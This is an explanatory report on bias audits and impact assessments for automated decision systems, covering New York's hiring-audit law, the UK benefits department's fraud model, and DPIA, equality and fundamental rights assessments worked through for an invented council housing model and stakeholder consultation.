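A tool can select two groups at the same rate, or make mistakes about them at the same rate, but often not both. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women can do it. The first tool below makes no mistakes. The second interviews equal numbers of men and women and makes as few mistakes as that allows.

| | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
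| --- | --- | --- |
| Men selected | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women selected | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Capable men rejected | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Capable women rejected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Men selected who can't do the job | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Women selected who can't do the job | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |

The first tool makes no errors, yet it fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. The second has equal selection rates but rejects ten capable men.

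Better engineering won't remove the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates. Let *p* be the share of a group who can do the job, *t* the share of capable people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it selects. The group's selection rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, their selection rates differ by the difference in *p* times (*t* − *f*). That gap is zero only if men and women are equally likely to be capable, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than random selection.

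A third measure, the share of selected people who can do the job, can conflict with the other two. If the tool selects 80 per cent of capable people and 20 per cent of the rest, whatever their sex, then 80 per cent of the men it selects can do the job but only 63 per cent of the women it selects can.

The choice depends largely on how much the team trusts its count of capable people. If the job legally requires a licence that 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold, equal error rates make sense. If "capable" means that past managers gave similar people good reviews, and those managers underrated women, the figure of 30 is biased, and even a tool with no measured errors would preserve that bias.

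*The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, the UK government's report on four projects it funded to tackle bias, found that organisations lack guidance on choosing a measure of bias. It also warned that purely technical fixes may breach equality law. A British retailer that lowered the pass mark for women until women and men passed at the same rate would usually be discriminating against the men who missed out. Changing the job advert or dropping an unnecessary requirement carries much less legal risk.

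### What New York employers published

Few employers posted audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits by early November 2024, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although by an industry estimate more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

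The other 98 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use the software to rank or reject anyone, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and outsiders cannot check. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that when an employer's website has no audit, nobody can tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

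The published audits were often poor evidence. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if it contributed little or none of that data. Where there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results couldn't show whether the tool was biased.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance*, which examined 13 reports, had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit with a dozen ratios counts towards the 53 per cent if just one of them is below 0.8. All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

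Missing data could change many of these results. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move, as with the 50 blank answers above, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

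New York City did little to enforce Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest summary, though they write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found minimal non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations. When they made test complaints through the city's helpline, most never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

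The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, or to investigate all 17. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant whom a tool rejects may not know that the tool exists, let alone that its audit is missing.

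### The UK benefits department's fraud model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. An official reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay.

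The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was slow to release its bias tests. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department promised to publish its analysis.

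DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The department compared how often the model referred requests from each group to an official, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the official refused the advance. The results are ratios, so a figure of 2 means that an outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group. Using a version of the four-fifths rule, the department treated ratios outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

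| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people over 65 about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

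The department reasoned that a higher referral rate is acceptable if the referrals are also more often correct. The results for people aged 55 to 65 clearly fail this test. For non-UK nationals, the two measures lead to different conclusions about fairness. Their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, but the model referred them 2.27 times as often. On these figures, a non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred.

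The department should have looked more closely at the result for couples. The model referred couples nearly as often as single people, but those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. By the department's own logic, the model was referring far too many couples, yet the department called the outcome "good" because both ratios were below 1.

Whether a referral counts as correct also depends on the officials' decisions. If officials are more willing to refuse foreign applicants, the model's referrals of foreigners will look more accurate than they are. The model also learns from past decisions like these. The department reduces this risk by mixing in low-risk cases and by not telling officials which requests the model selected.

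The department reported measuring only one protected characteristic, age. Too few referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to test race, sex or disability. It also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so the 2.27 figure is more serious in law than the assessment suggests. The department could survey a sample of the people it refers, so Amnesty International was too pessimistic when it told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

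The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model. It admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it. Retraining can move a bias instead of removing it, as Amsterdam found when its corrected welfare model showed new biases in a pilot. The department defended its model by saying that officials make every decision, that the median delay for approved requests is one day, and that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks. The direct savings are a small benefit to weigh against a disparity of this size. Trendall reports that they were under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

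In December 2025, the department published a transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 entries, saying they could help fraudsters. That reason is plausible for details of the model's architecture, but less plausible for whether the training data were complete and representative.

In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that confidential evidence assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That doesn't explain the 2.27, since other inputs can act as proxies for nationality. The IMA may have seen separate figures for EU citizens, but the public has not. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit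 Reviews* (2026) reports that by November the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

### Where the law requires bias testing

Local Law 144 is unusual in prescribing a calculation. Elsewhere, the duty is usually broader and less precise.

No British statute requires a bias audit, but since *Bridges* a public body that doesn't check whether its software is biased risks breaching the public sector equality duty. Private employers have no such duty, though they are liable if a tool discriminates. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test for unintended bias before launch. California's employment regulations don't require testing, but since October 2025 an employer's testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination claim.

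From December 2027, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and benefits, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They will also have to take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The duty concerns the data more than the results a particular employer gets.

### What a clean audit cannot show

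A good impact ratio covers only the groups and the step that the auditor measured. Local Law 144 audits leave out age, disability and pregnancy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The retailer's tool could select men and women at the same rate, and a manager could then phone only the men. The figures also leave out people who didn't apply because there was no bus.

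Some biased AI systems cause harm without selecting or rejecting anyone. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on decisions such as hiring and child protection. Researchers also recognise stereotyping in everyday exchanges as a harm. For example, a careers chatbot might keep suggesting cleaning jobs to women, but it doesn't decide who gets a job, so there is no selection rate to audit.

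A bias audit also cannot establish that a system is useful. A tool that chose warehouse staff by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample. The council's emergency housing model could pass every comparison between groups even if a shorter application form would have got people in every group housed sooner.

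## One project put through every assessment: overlaps, differences and legal force

A council planning the emergency housing model would face several of these assessments at once. Suppose a caseworker currently interviews every applicant for twenty minutes. The council wants to replace the interview with an online form because the model needs text in a fixed format. It would spend the time saved on urgent cases. People without internet access could still apply by phone. The findings below are invented.

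### As a British council

The stakeholder impact assessment (SIA) would identify what applicants would lose without the interview. The template by Leslie and colleagues includes a question about "meaningful human connection", which a caseworker could answer by describing the twenty-minute interview. She notices when a caller goes quiet because someone has walked into the room, and she tells people who won't get a room which night shelter has space. A team doing only a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) might record the change as an improvement, since the council would collect less information about each person. The SIA would also cover the caseworkers, who may get worse at judging urgency after two years of starting from a score.

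The DPIA would cover people who never applied but whose details are in the applications. A woman fleeing a violent partner may have to name him and describe what he did. The council then holds personal data about him, and he can ask for a copy. The council should use the DPIA to work out how staff will answer him without revealing where she is. The team would also find a clause in the draft contract that lets the supplier keep applications for a year to improve its product for other customers. The SIA's one question on privacy is unlikely to lead a team to either problem.

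The equality impact assessment (EIA) would cover groups that the council's data don't identify. A local charity tells the equality officer that many of the gay teenagers it helps left home after a row with their parents and now sleep on friends' sofas. The model has learned to treat "staying with friends" as safe, because caseworkers usually did. A bias audit of the council's data couldn't detect the effect on gay applicants, because the application form doesn't ask about sexual orientation. The equality duty also covers good relations between groups, so if a rumour spread that the computer puts refugees first, the council might need to publish a plain account of how the scores work.

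A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) would focus on what an applicant can do about a mistake. The council lets people challenge a refusal, but an applicant with a low score who is still waiting on the ninth day has no refusal to challenge. Data protection law lets people contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone, which doesn't help her either, because caseworkers make the decisions. The council could let anyone who has waited three days insist that a manager read their form.

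The bias audit would measure how well the model finds urgent cases in different groups of applicants. Two experienced caseworkers go through 300 old cases and mark 90 as urgent. The model finds 72 of the 90, or 80 per cent. The auditor then separates the urgent cases by how well the applicant writes English. The model finds 60 of the 66 from fluent writers (91 per cent) but only 12 of the 24 from the rest (50 per cent). A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The other assessments could make a team suspect a problem with language, but they wouldn't show that the model misses half the urgent cases in this group. The true miss rate may be even higher, because the caseworkers could have misread some of the same short, badly spelled forms.

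### As an EU council

A city in an EU country would need a DPIA for the same reasons. The British equality duty wouldn't apply. EU law forbids discrimination but doesn't generally require councils to write an EIA, though national law may. The SIA and the HRIA would still be voluntary.

The biggest difference is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the city needs only if the model counts as high-risk. Examples from the European Commission suggest that it does. One is a system that evaluates social housing applicants for eligibility, urgency and priority. The city's model wouldn't judge eligibility, but neither would the system in another example, which sets priorities for home care among people already eligible. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in June 2026, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The firm also explains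 that the Act's exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, and the housing model profiles every applicant.

Handing the service to a housing association probably wouldn't remove the duty, because the recitals in *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems* count housing among public services.

In the FRIA, the city must describe human oversight "according to the instructions for use". The supplier's instructions are written for caseworkers who read each form before they see its score, but the city's software shows the score first, in large red or green figures. A DPIA team could easily write "a caseworker makes every decision" without comparing the screen with the instructions.

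To check whether the model treats Roma applicants fairly, the city would have a different legal route. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process data about ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The city would first have to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It might therefore start with pairs of invented applications that differ only in details suggesting Roma origin. If it used real ethnicity data, it would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias and keep them from other parties, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

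The amendment permits this testing but doesn't require it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and its partners, objects that the change could normalise the use of very sensitive data in AI. A Roma family might reasonably have the same worry about a council list of Roma applicants, even if the list is meant to protect them.

### The assessments side by side

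The table covers the housing model in England and in an EU country. HRIA here includes HUDERIA.

| | SIA | DPIA (UK and EU) | EIA (England) | HRIA | FRIA (EU) | Bias audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Yardstick** | Four broad values | Necessity, proportionality and risks to people's rights | Three equality aims | International human rights | EU Charter rights | A chosen measure of fairness |
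| **Trigger** | Any AI project | Processing likely to be high risk | Any public function | The organisation's choice | A listed high-risk use | The organisation's choice, or a need for evidence |
| **Who does it** | Project team | Controller | Public authority | Project team or experts | Public bodies and certain other deployers | Internal or outside auditor |
| **When** | Design, development and use | Before processing | Before the decision, and afterwards | Ideally before launch, then repeatedly | Before first use | Once there are outputs |
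| **Obligation** | Voluntary | Statute | Statutory duty to consider equality, but no set document | Voluntary | Statute, from 2 December 2027 | No general duty, but equality law can make testing necessary |
| **Publication** | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Public bodies register a summary | Optional |
| **Outside check** | None | Regulator, if residual risk is high | Regulator or court, usually after a complaint | None | Authority receives it but need not approve it | Only if the auditor is independent |
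| **If the council fails** | No penalty | Fine, or an order to stop | A court can cancel the decision | No penalty for skipping it, but people can sue over breached rights | Mostly left to each country | Weaker defence in a discrimination case |

The assessments that cover the most have the least legal force. Nobody can penalise the council for ignoring the lost interview in its SIA, but a regulator can fine it for skipping a DPIA. The DPIA is also the only assessment that can require the council to consult an outside body before launch.

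### Harms that fall between DPIAs and EIAs

Leslie and colleagues argue that DPIAs and EIAs cover only part of the harm. The housing project supports this argument, but less strongly than they suggest.

The clearest gap is the loss of human contact. The EIA would cover it if one protected group relied on the interview more than others, as women fleeing violence probably do. But a man in his forties who has lost his job and his flat would also go without the interview, and neither assessment gives the council much reason to consider him.

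An EIA covers people who can't afford internet access only as far as they are also, for instance, older or disabled. A DPIA should cover all of them, because the council is scoring their personal data and economic disadvantage is one of the risks a DPIA must consider. A DPIA team that doesn't compare phone applications with online ones has failed to assess a risk that the law already covers.

A DPIA and an EIA only partly cover the effect on a neighbourhood. A DPIA deals poorly with residents who have never applied for housing but lose their advice centre because of the scores. An EIA would include them if the estate had, say, an unusually large Bangladeshi population, but not if its residents were demographically similar to the rest of the borough.

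EDRi likewise accepts that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but says most organisations focus on data security. It gives no figures, but Mantelero found much the same. If they are right, doing the DPIA properly would close some of the gap that the SIA is meant to fill. An invented project can show that a gap is possible, but not how large it is.

A team that completes an SIA still needs the narrower assessments. It could answer all the SIA's questions about society and the biosphere and still send a violent man his former partner's new address.

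### What a team can share, and what it can't

Most of the factual work for these assessments overlaps. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) reports that, of the 25 high-risk uses it identified in the AI Act, 22 always require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the other three sometimes do. Nearly every deployer that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will therefore have a DPIA to draw on.

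Pandit and Rintamäki also identified the information each assessment needs. They found 18 items for a DPIA, including the purpose, the people, the data, the scale and the degree of automation. Much of this is also useful for a FRIA. For the FRIA they added details about how people encounter the system, such as whether they know about it and whether they can check or change its output. Knowing about the system matters because an applicant can't report that a computer misread her form if she doesn't know that a computer scored it.

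The housing team can use one description of the system, one list of the people it affects and one set of test results across the assessments. The list should start with everyone the project could affect, including residents who never apply. A team that starts with data subjects, as it would in a DPIA, may overlook the others.

The *legal test* can't be shared. Take the finding that the model misses half the urgent cases from people who write little English:

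- In the DPIA, the council must decide whether such an inaccurate score is necessary and proportionate.
- Under the equality duty, the people approving the project must properly consider a gap that will mostly affect ethnic minorities.
- In a human rights assessment, the team must judge how badly a missed family could suffer and what it could do about the mistake.

The council could satisfy the equality duty if its leaders study the gap carefully and add a safeguard before approving the model. The data protection regulator could still conclude that the scoring isn't justified, because a shorter form would cut the wait with less intrusion.

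Teams can share a list of safeguards, but a safeguard that solves one problem may cause another. Texting deaf applicants is a sensible result of the EIA, but if a violent partner reads a woman's phone, a text about emergency housing could put her in danger. The equality officer may not think of this, and the data protection officer may never see the EIA. The council could let applicants choose how and when it contacts them.

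### How a FRIA can refer back to a DPIA

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how Article 27(4) changed. The original text said that where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA duties, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. It was unclear whether deployers had to repeat the material. Under the new text, a deployer doing a FRIA may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them in, and the Commission's template must allow both.

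The permission covers only duties that the DPIA already meets. The table applies it to the six parts of the city's FRIA.

| Part of the FRIA | What the DPIA may already contain | What the city should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | What happens to each application, from arrival to deletion | When caseworkers see the score and what they do with it |
| Period and frequency | How long the city keeps the data | Hourly scoring for the two years of the contract |
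| People and groups | Applicants and the people they name | Residents who could lose their advice centre |
| Risks of harm | Leaks and wrong scores | The supplier's warning that short forms score badly |
| Human oversight | A caseworker makes every decision | Whether the screen, training and time per case match the instructions |
| Response to harm | How to correct wrong data | Who can suspend the model, and how applicants can complain about a delay |

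A city that wrote only "see DPIA" six times would leave out everything in the last column. EDRi fears that some deployers will do this and claim that the DPIA covers the whole FRIA when it doesn't. The new text gives them no right to do so, but nobody has to check the FRIA before launch.

*AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), is more positive than EDRi's paper. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its own guide to FRIAs. During the negotiations it saw a risk that DPIAs would effectively replace FRIAs, but it welcomed the final text because deployers must still assess fundamental rights. ECNL also signed EDRi's paper, so the two organisations differ mainly in emphasis. Both want deployers to reuse what is relevant and worry that some will do nothing more.

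Copying the relevant text from the DPIA into the FRIA is usually better than referring to it. The authority that receives the FRIA may not have the DPIA, in which case it can't look up a reference to "section 3.2". If the city later rewrites section 3.2, the meaning of the FRIA will also change, perhaps without the FRIA team noticing.

### The Catalan combined template

The Catalan form from dpdenxarxa.cat combines the DPIA and the FRIA in one 64-page document. The team first describes the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, then decides separately whether it needs each assessment. The DPIA comes next, followed by the FRIA with its tables for rating each right. In *Renovacio app AIPD*, the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) says the aim of joining the two is to reduce the burden on organisations.

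The form has some good features for the housing project. Near the beginning, the team must say whether the AI could affect the rights of the people concerned "or third parties", where it can mention the residents near the advice centre. The team must also say whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same results. It decides separately whether each assessment is necessary, so a "no" for one doesn't rule out the other.

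But the FRIA looks like an appendix, since going by the index it takes up five pages while the DPIA takes up 40, 18 of them on data security. The page counts exaggerate the difference, because a team fills in the FRIA tables again for each right and the FRIA also draws on the shared description. Still, that description is headed "in relation to data processing", so a team could spend most of a week on passwords and retention periods before it considers the lost interview.

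### One merged assessment or several?

The best reason to merge the assessments is that separate teams can contradict one another. One team might write in the DPIA that the supplier deletes applications immediately, while another relies in the EIA on the supplier keeping them for a year to check for bias. Someone writing a single document would be more likely to notice the contradiction. Merging also saves time, and a small council that has to fill in four forms may write empty answers in all of them. Mantelero is sceptical of relying on DPIAs but argues that a FRIA must be integrated with the other risk assessments an organisation has to do.

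The main objection is that the most familiar assessment tends to dominate the others. Councils already have data protection officers, forms and a regulator that can fine them. If the team gives the project one overall rating, it may choose "medium" because the database is secure, which hides the danger to families the model misses. EDRi's concern about FRIAs being reduced to DPIAs is an example of this problem. An SIA could also displace the others if a team wrote warmly about community but never checked its legal basis for using old medical letters.

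The documents also have different readers. A data protection regulator may need details of the council's security measures, which the council shouldn't publish. Residents need to know whom the model disadvantages. If one file contains both, the council may keep all of it confidential.

The council should therefore write one project description, one list of affected people and one list of safeguards, shared by all the assessments, then a short, separate conclusion under each legal test, with a named person responsible for each. UK law allows this, and an EU city can do much the same before it fills in the Commission's FRIA template.

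*AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, goes a little further. It suggests a joint description, a map of data subjects and wider groups, a checklist of the remaining legal requirements, and then a combined risk analysis with one set of safeguards. The first three steps are sensible. In the last, the team should rate each kind of harm separately, because a combined rating lets the standard for one kind of harm override the others.

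### A workable order

The team needs several kinds of expertise from the start. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) reports that trials of its FRIA model showed the need for people who understand AI, fundamental rights and risk management. An award entry is bound to present the model favourably, but the advice fits the housing project. The council should add a caseworker, because the others may not know what happens in the interview.

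1. **Decide whether the project needs AI.** The opening questions of the SIA are useful here. The team should try the shorter form before it pays for a model.
2. **Describe the system and list everyone it could affect.** The team should speak to some of these people before it treats the list as complete.
3. **Find out which duties apply and when.** An EU city that starts using the model before December 2027 can do its FRIA later, but it needs its DPIA straight away.
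4. **Complete a first DPIA before using any old applications.** Training or testing the model on them is already processing personal data, so the council can't wait for the bias audit.
5. **Start the equality and human rights work before signing the contract.** The council can still insist on a right to test the model and remove the clause that lets the supplier keep applications.
6. **Test the model on old cases and revise every assessment.** If it misses half the urgent cases in one group, the DPIA, the EIA and the human rights assessment all need to change.
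7. **Check the safeguards together.** Each should have an owner and a deadline, and every specialist should look for harms that another specialist's safeguard could cause.
8. **Give the decision-makers each conclusion separately.** They should see the strongest reason to stop under each test. This is also the time to consult the data protection regulator, if the council has to, and for an EU city to complete any FRIA that is due.
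9. **Agree on what will trigger a review.** A new version of the model, a new use for the scores or an average wait of more than six days should all send the team back to the shared description, and then to each conclusion that depends on it.

The amount of work should depend on the project. For a spelling checker that keeps no personal data, the team could probably finish the first three steps in an afternoon and record why it stopped there.

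## How affected people are asked what could go wrong before a system is built

If a council team asks only office staff who its emergency housing model might harm and how, it will miss harms that applicants, caseworkers and charities know about. The law gives the team good reasons to consult these groups but seldom requires it to.

### What the law requires

Article 35(9) of the GDPR and the UK GDPR requires the controller in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate". Under 2017 guidance from European regulators, the controller can use a survey, a study or a question to staff representatives, and should record its reasons if it asks nobody or goes against the views it receives. A council could therefore complete a DPIA without consulting anyone by writing a sentence about why consultation wasn't appropriate.

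The public sector equality duty doesn't mention consultation, though public bodies often need to consult people to comply with it. The rules are stricter outside England. Welsh public bodies must involve people who represent protected groups when they assess a policy's impact, and equality schemes in Northern Ireland must include consultation.

If a British public body does consult, the courts expect it to do so fairly. The Supreme Court approved four rules in a 2014 case about council tax support in Haringey. The body must consult while it can still change the proposal, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and consider the answers conscientiously. A council that consults applicants after signing a three-year contract for a model has probably broken the first rule.

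Recital 96 of the AI Act only suggests consultation for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and a recital can't create a duty. CECU criticises Article 27 for its "minimal procedural safeguards" and wants affected people to take an active part.

The voluntary methods, such as the stakeholder impact assessment and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, call for more. The most practical British material is the Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025), which the Institute developed with Ministry of Justice staff.

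### Whom to ask

The booklet's first exercise is to describe the system and list the groups with a stake in it. The prompts cover who is already interested, whom the system will affect most, who most needs its benefits, whose rights are at stake, and who has power or influence. Power matters because a landlords' association will answer any consultation the council runs, while someone leaving prison with no address won't hear about it.

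One prompt concerns groups with "both protected and vulnerable characteristics", but the booklet has no method for ranking them. A simple method is to rate each group's *exposure* (how much of the group the system could reach) and *vulnerability* (how badly a mistake would hurt its members and how little they could do about it), then start with the groups that rate high on both. The entries here are invented.

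| Group | Exposure | Vulnerability | How to reach them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People leaving prison with nowhere to live | High: most will apply, with no recent address to put on the form | High: a night on the street could break their release conditions | Interviews through a resettlement charity |
| Families facing eviction | High: the model will score all who apply | Medium: most have some weeks to prepare | A survey of last year's applicants |
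| People who sleep rough and never apply | Unknown | High | An outreach worker they already know |
| Caseworkers | High: they will see scores all day | Low | A meeting without their managers |
| Local landlords | Low | Low | A newsletter |

The team shouldn't treat "unknown" as "low". People who sleep rough might apply if they could do it without a phone, and the council is about to require one.

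The next exercise, like HUDERIA's "positionality reflection", is about the team's own blind spots. Team members think about their personal characteristics, education, work and social class, though nobody has to share the answers. They also consider their institution, including whether they can object to a decision. That last question may be the most useful, because a junior analyst who can't tell her manager that the model is a bad idea probably won't pass on the same objection from an applicant.

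The exercise can easily end with team members admitting the limits of their experience but changing nothing about the project. If nobody on the team has ever been homeless, they know that they may misjudge homelessness, but they still don't know how. They should finish the exercise by naming somebody to invite who has been homeless.

### How much say people get

The Alan Turing Institute describes four levels of participation, and a team can choose a different level for each group. The housing examples are invented.

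| Level | What people can do | Suggested means | Housing model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | Learn what the team has decided | Newsletters, post, app notifications | A letter tells applicants that a model will score them |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | Online surveys, short interviews | Past applicants say how they want the council to contact them |
| Partner | Help choose the topics and share in decisions | Focus groups | Applicants and caseworkers agree on a definition of "urgent" |
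| Empower | Set the agenda and make decisions | Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies, co-design | A jury of residents decides whether the council buys the model |

The Institute rates people's influence as low at the first two levels. Even in a large online survey, the team running it chooses all the questions.

Using the suggested methods doesn't guarantee the intended level of participation, either. If the team listens to a focus group and then decides alone, it has only consulted the group. Citizens' juries usually make recommendations, which officials can reject. The council should therefore commit itself before the first meeting, for example by promising that its cabinet will either follow the jury's verdict or publish, within a month, its reasons for not doing so.

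People can also do a lot of work on a project without having any say in it. *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* reviews 27 cases and distinguishes contributing labour or resources from helping to make rules and decisions. For example, former housing applicants who sort a council's old cases by urgency improve the training data, but they have no more influence than hired annotators unless they can also question what the council means by "urgent".

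In the booklet, one main goal of engagement is to gain a "social license", which a project has when the people it affects, especially those at risk of harm, accept its goals and likely effects. This goal can conflict with looking for harm, because a team that needs acceptance has a reason to invite the people most likely to accept the project. The team could reduce this temptation by letting a tenants' group or a homelessness charity choose some of the participants.

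The booklet's prompts end with the choice of method, so the team needs its own record of what happens after that. A good entry states what someone said, what the team did, why, and when it told that person. An entry might read, "Prison leavers said the 'last address' box makes it look as if they have somewhere to go. We added 'prison' as an answer. We told the charity on 3 March." Rejected suggestions need an entry even more, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the team considered them.

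### A workshop for NHS medical images

During the pandemic, the NHS built a national database of chest images from Covid patients. It then planned a broader National Medical Imaging Platform, which would collect images from across the country, let developers train and test AI on them, and distribute finished products to hospitals (Karpathakis, Pencheon and Cushnan, 2024, *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*).

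The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that developers complete an assessment before they could use the medical images. A data access committee would read the assessment and could refuse access. This makes the process stronger than most consultations, because a developer that ignored patients could be denied the data it needed.

The developers first describe, on their own, the system, the people it will affect, and what could go wrong. This takes three to five hours, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide for applicants, *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). If the committee lets the application proceed, the developers present the project to patients and the public.

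The NHS would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people who differ in age, gender, region, ethnicity, income, health and access to care. The panel doesn't have to be a representative sample of the population, which is sensible given its small size. If the NHS picked ten people at random, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of them came from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population.

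Panel members attend a two-hour introduction to algorithms and impact assessments. Between eight and twelve of them then take part in each three-hour workshop, which covers one project:

1. **Introductions** (10 minutes).
2. **The developers' presentation** (20 minutes). In plain English, they explain who they are, whether they make a profit, why they want to build the system, what data it uses, what it produces, who will use it and what harms they have already considered.
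3. **Questions** (20 minutes).
4. **Finding impacts** (45 to 60 minutes). The panel discusses the best, worst and most likely outcomes. The developers watch and speak only if the facilitator asks them for a fact.
5. **Ranking** (25 minutes). The panel groups similar impacts and votes on them with sticky dots.
6. **A break** (10 minutes), during which the developers read the results.
7. **The developers' questions** (25 minutes), so that they can check what people meant.
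8. **Closing** (5 minutes).

An expert on technology and society attends as a "critical friend" who helps the panel explore the system's impacts without arguing for or against it. Ideally, a clinician does the same for medical questions.

Suppose a company wants to train a model to spot possible lung cancer on chest X-rays and move those images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The table uses four of the workshop's prompts, but the answers and the company's responses are invented.

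| Prompt | What a panel member says | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What groups or individuals would be affected by this project?" | "People who went in about a broken rib. They'd open the app and see the word 'cancer'." | Proposes that a doctor phones before the result appears in the app |
| "Who will benefit most from this project and how?" | "People who get X-rays. My neighbour has been coughing since spring and can't take the morning off." | Can't fix this, and tells the committee so |
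| "Who could be harmed if this system fails?" | "The woman it misses. She goes to the back of the queue and waits longer than she does now." | Sets a maximum wait for every image |
| Which impact will be the "most difficult to detect"? | "I use a wheelchair, so they X-ray me sitting down. Does it know what that looks like?" | Tests the model separately on X-rays of seated patients |

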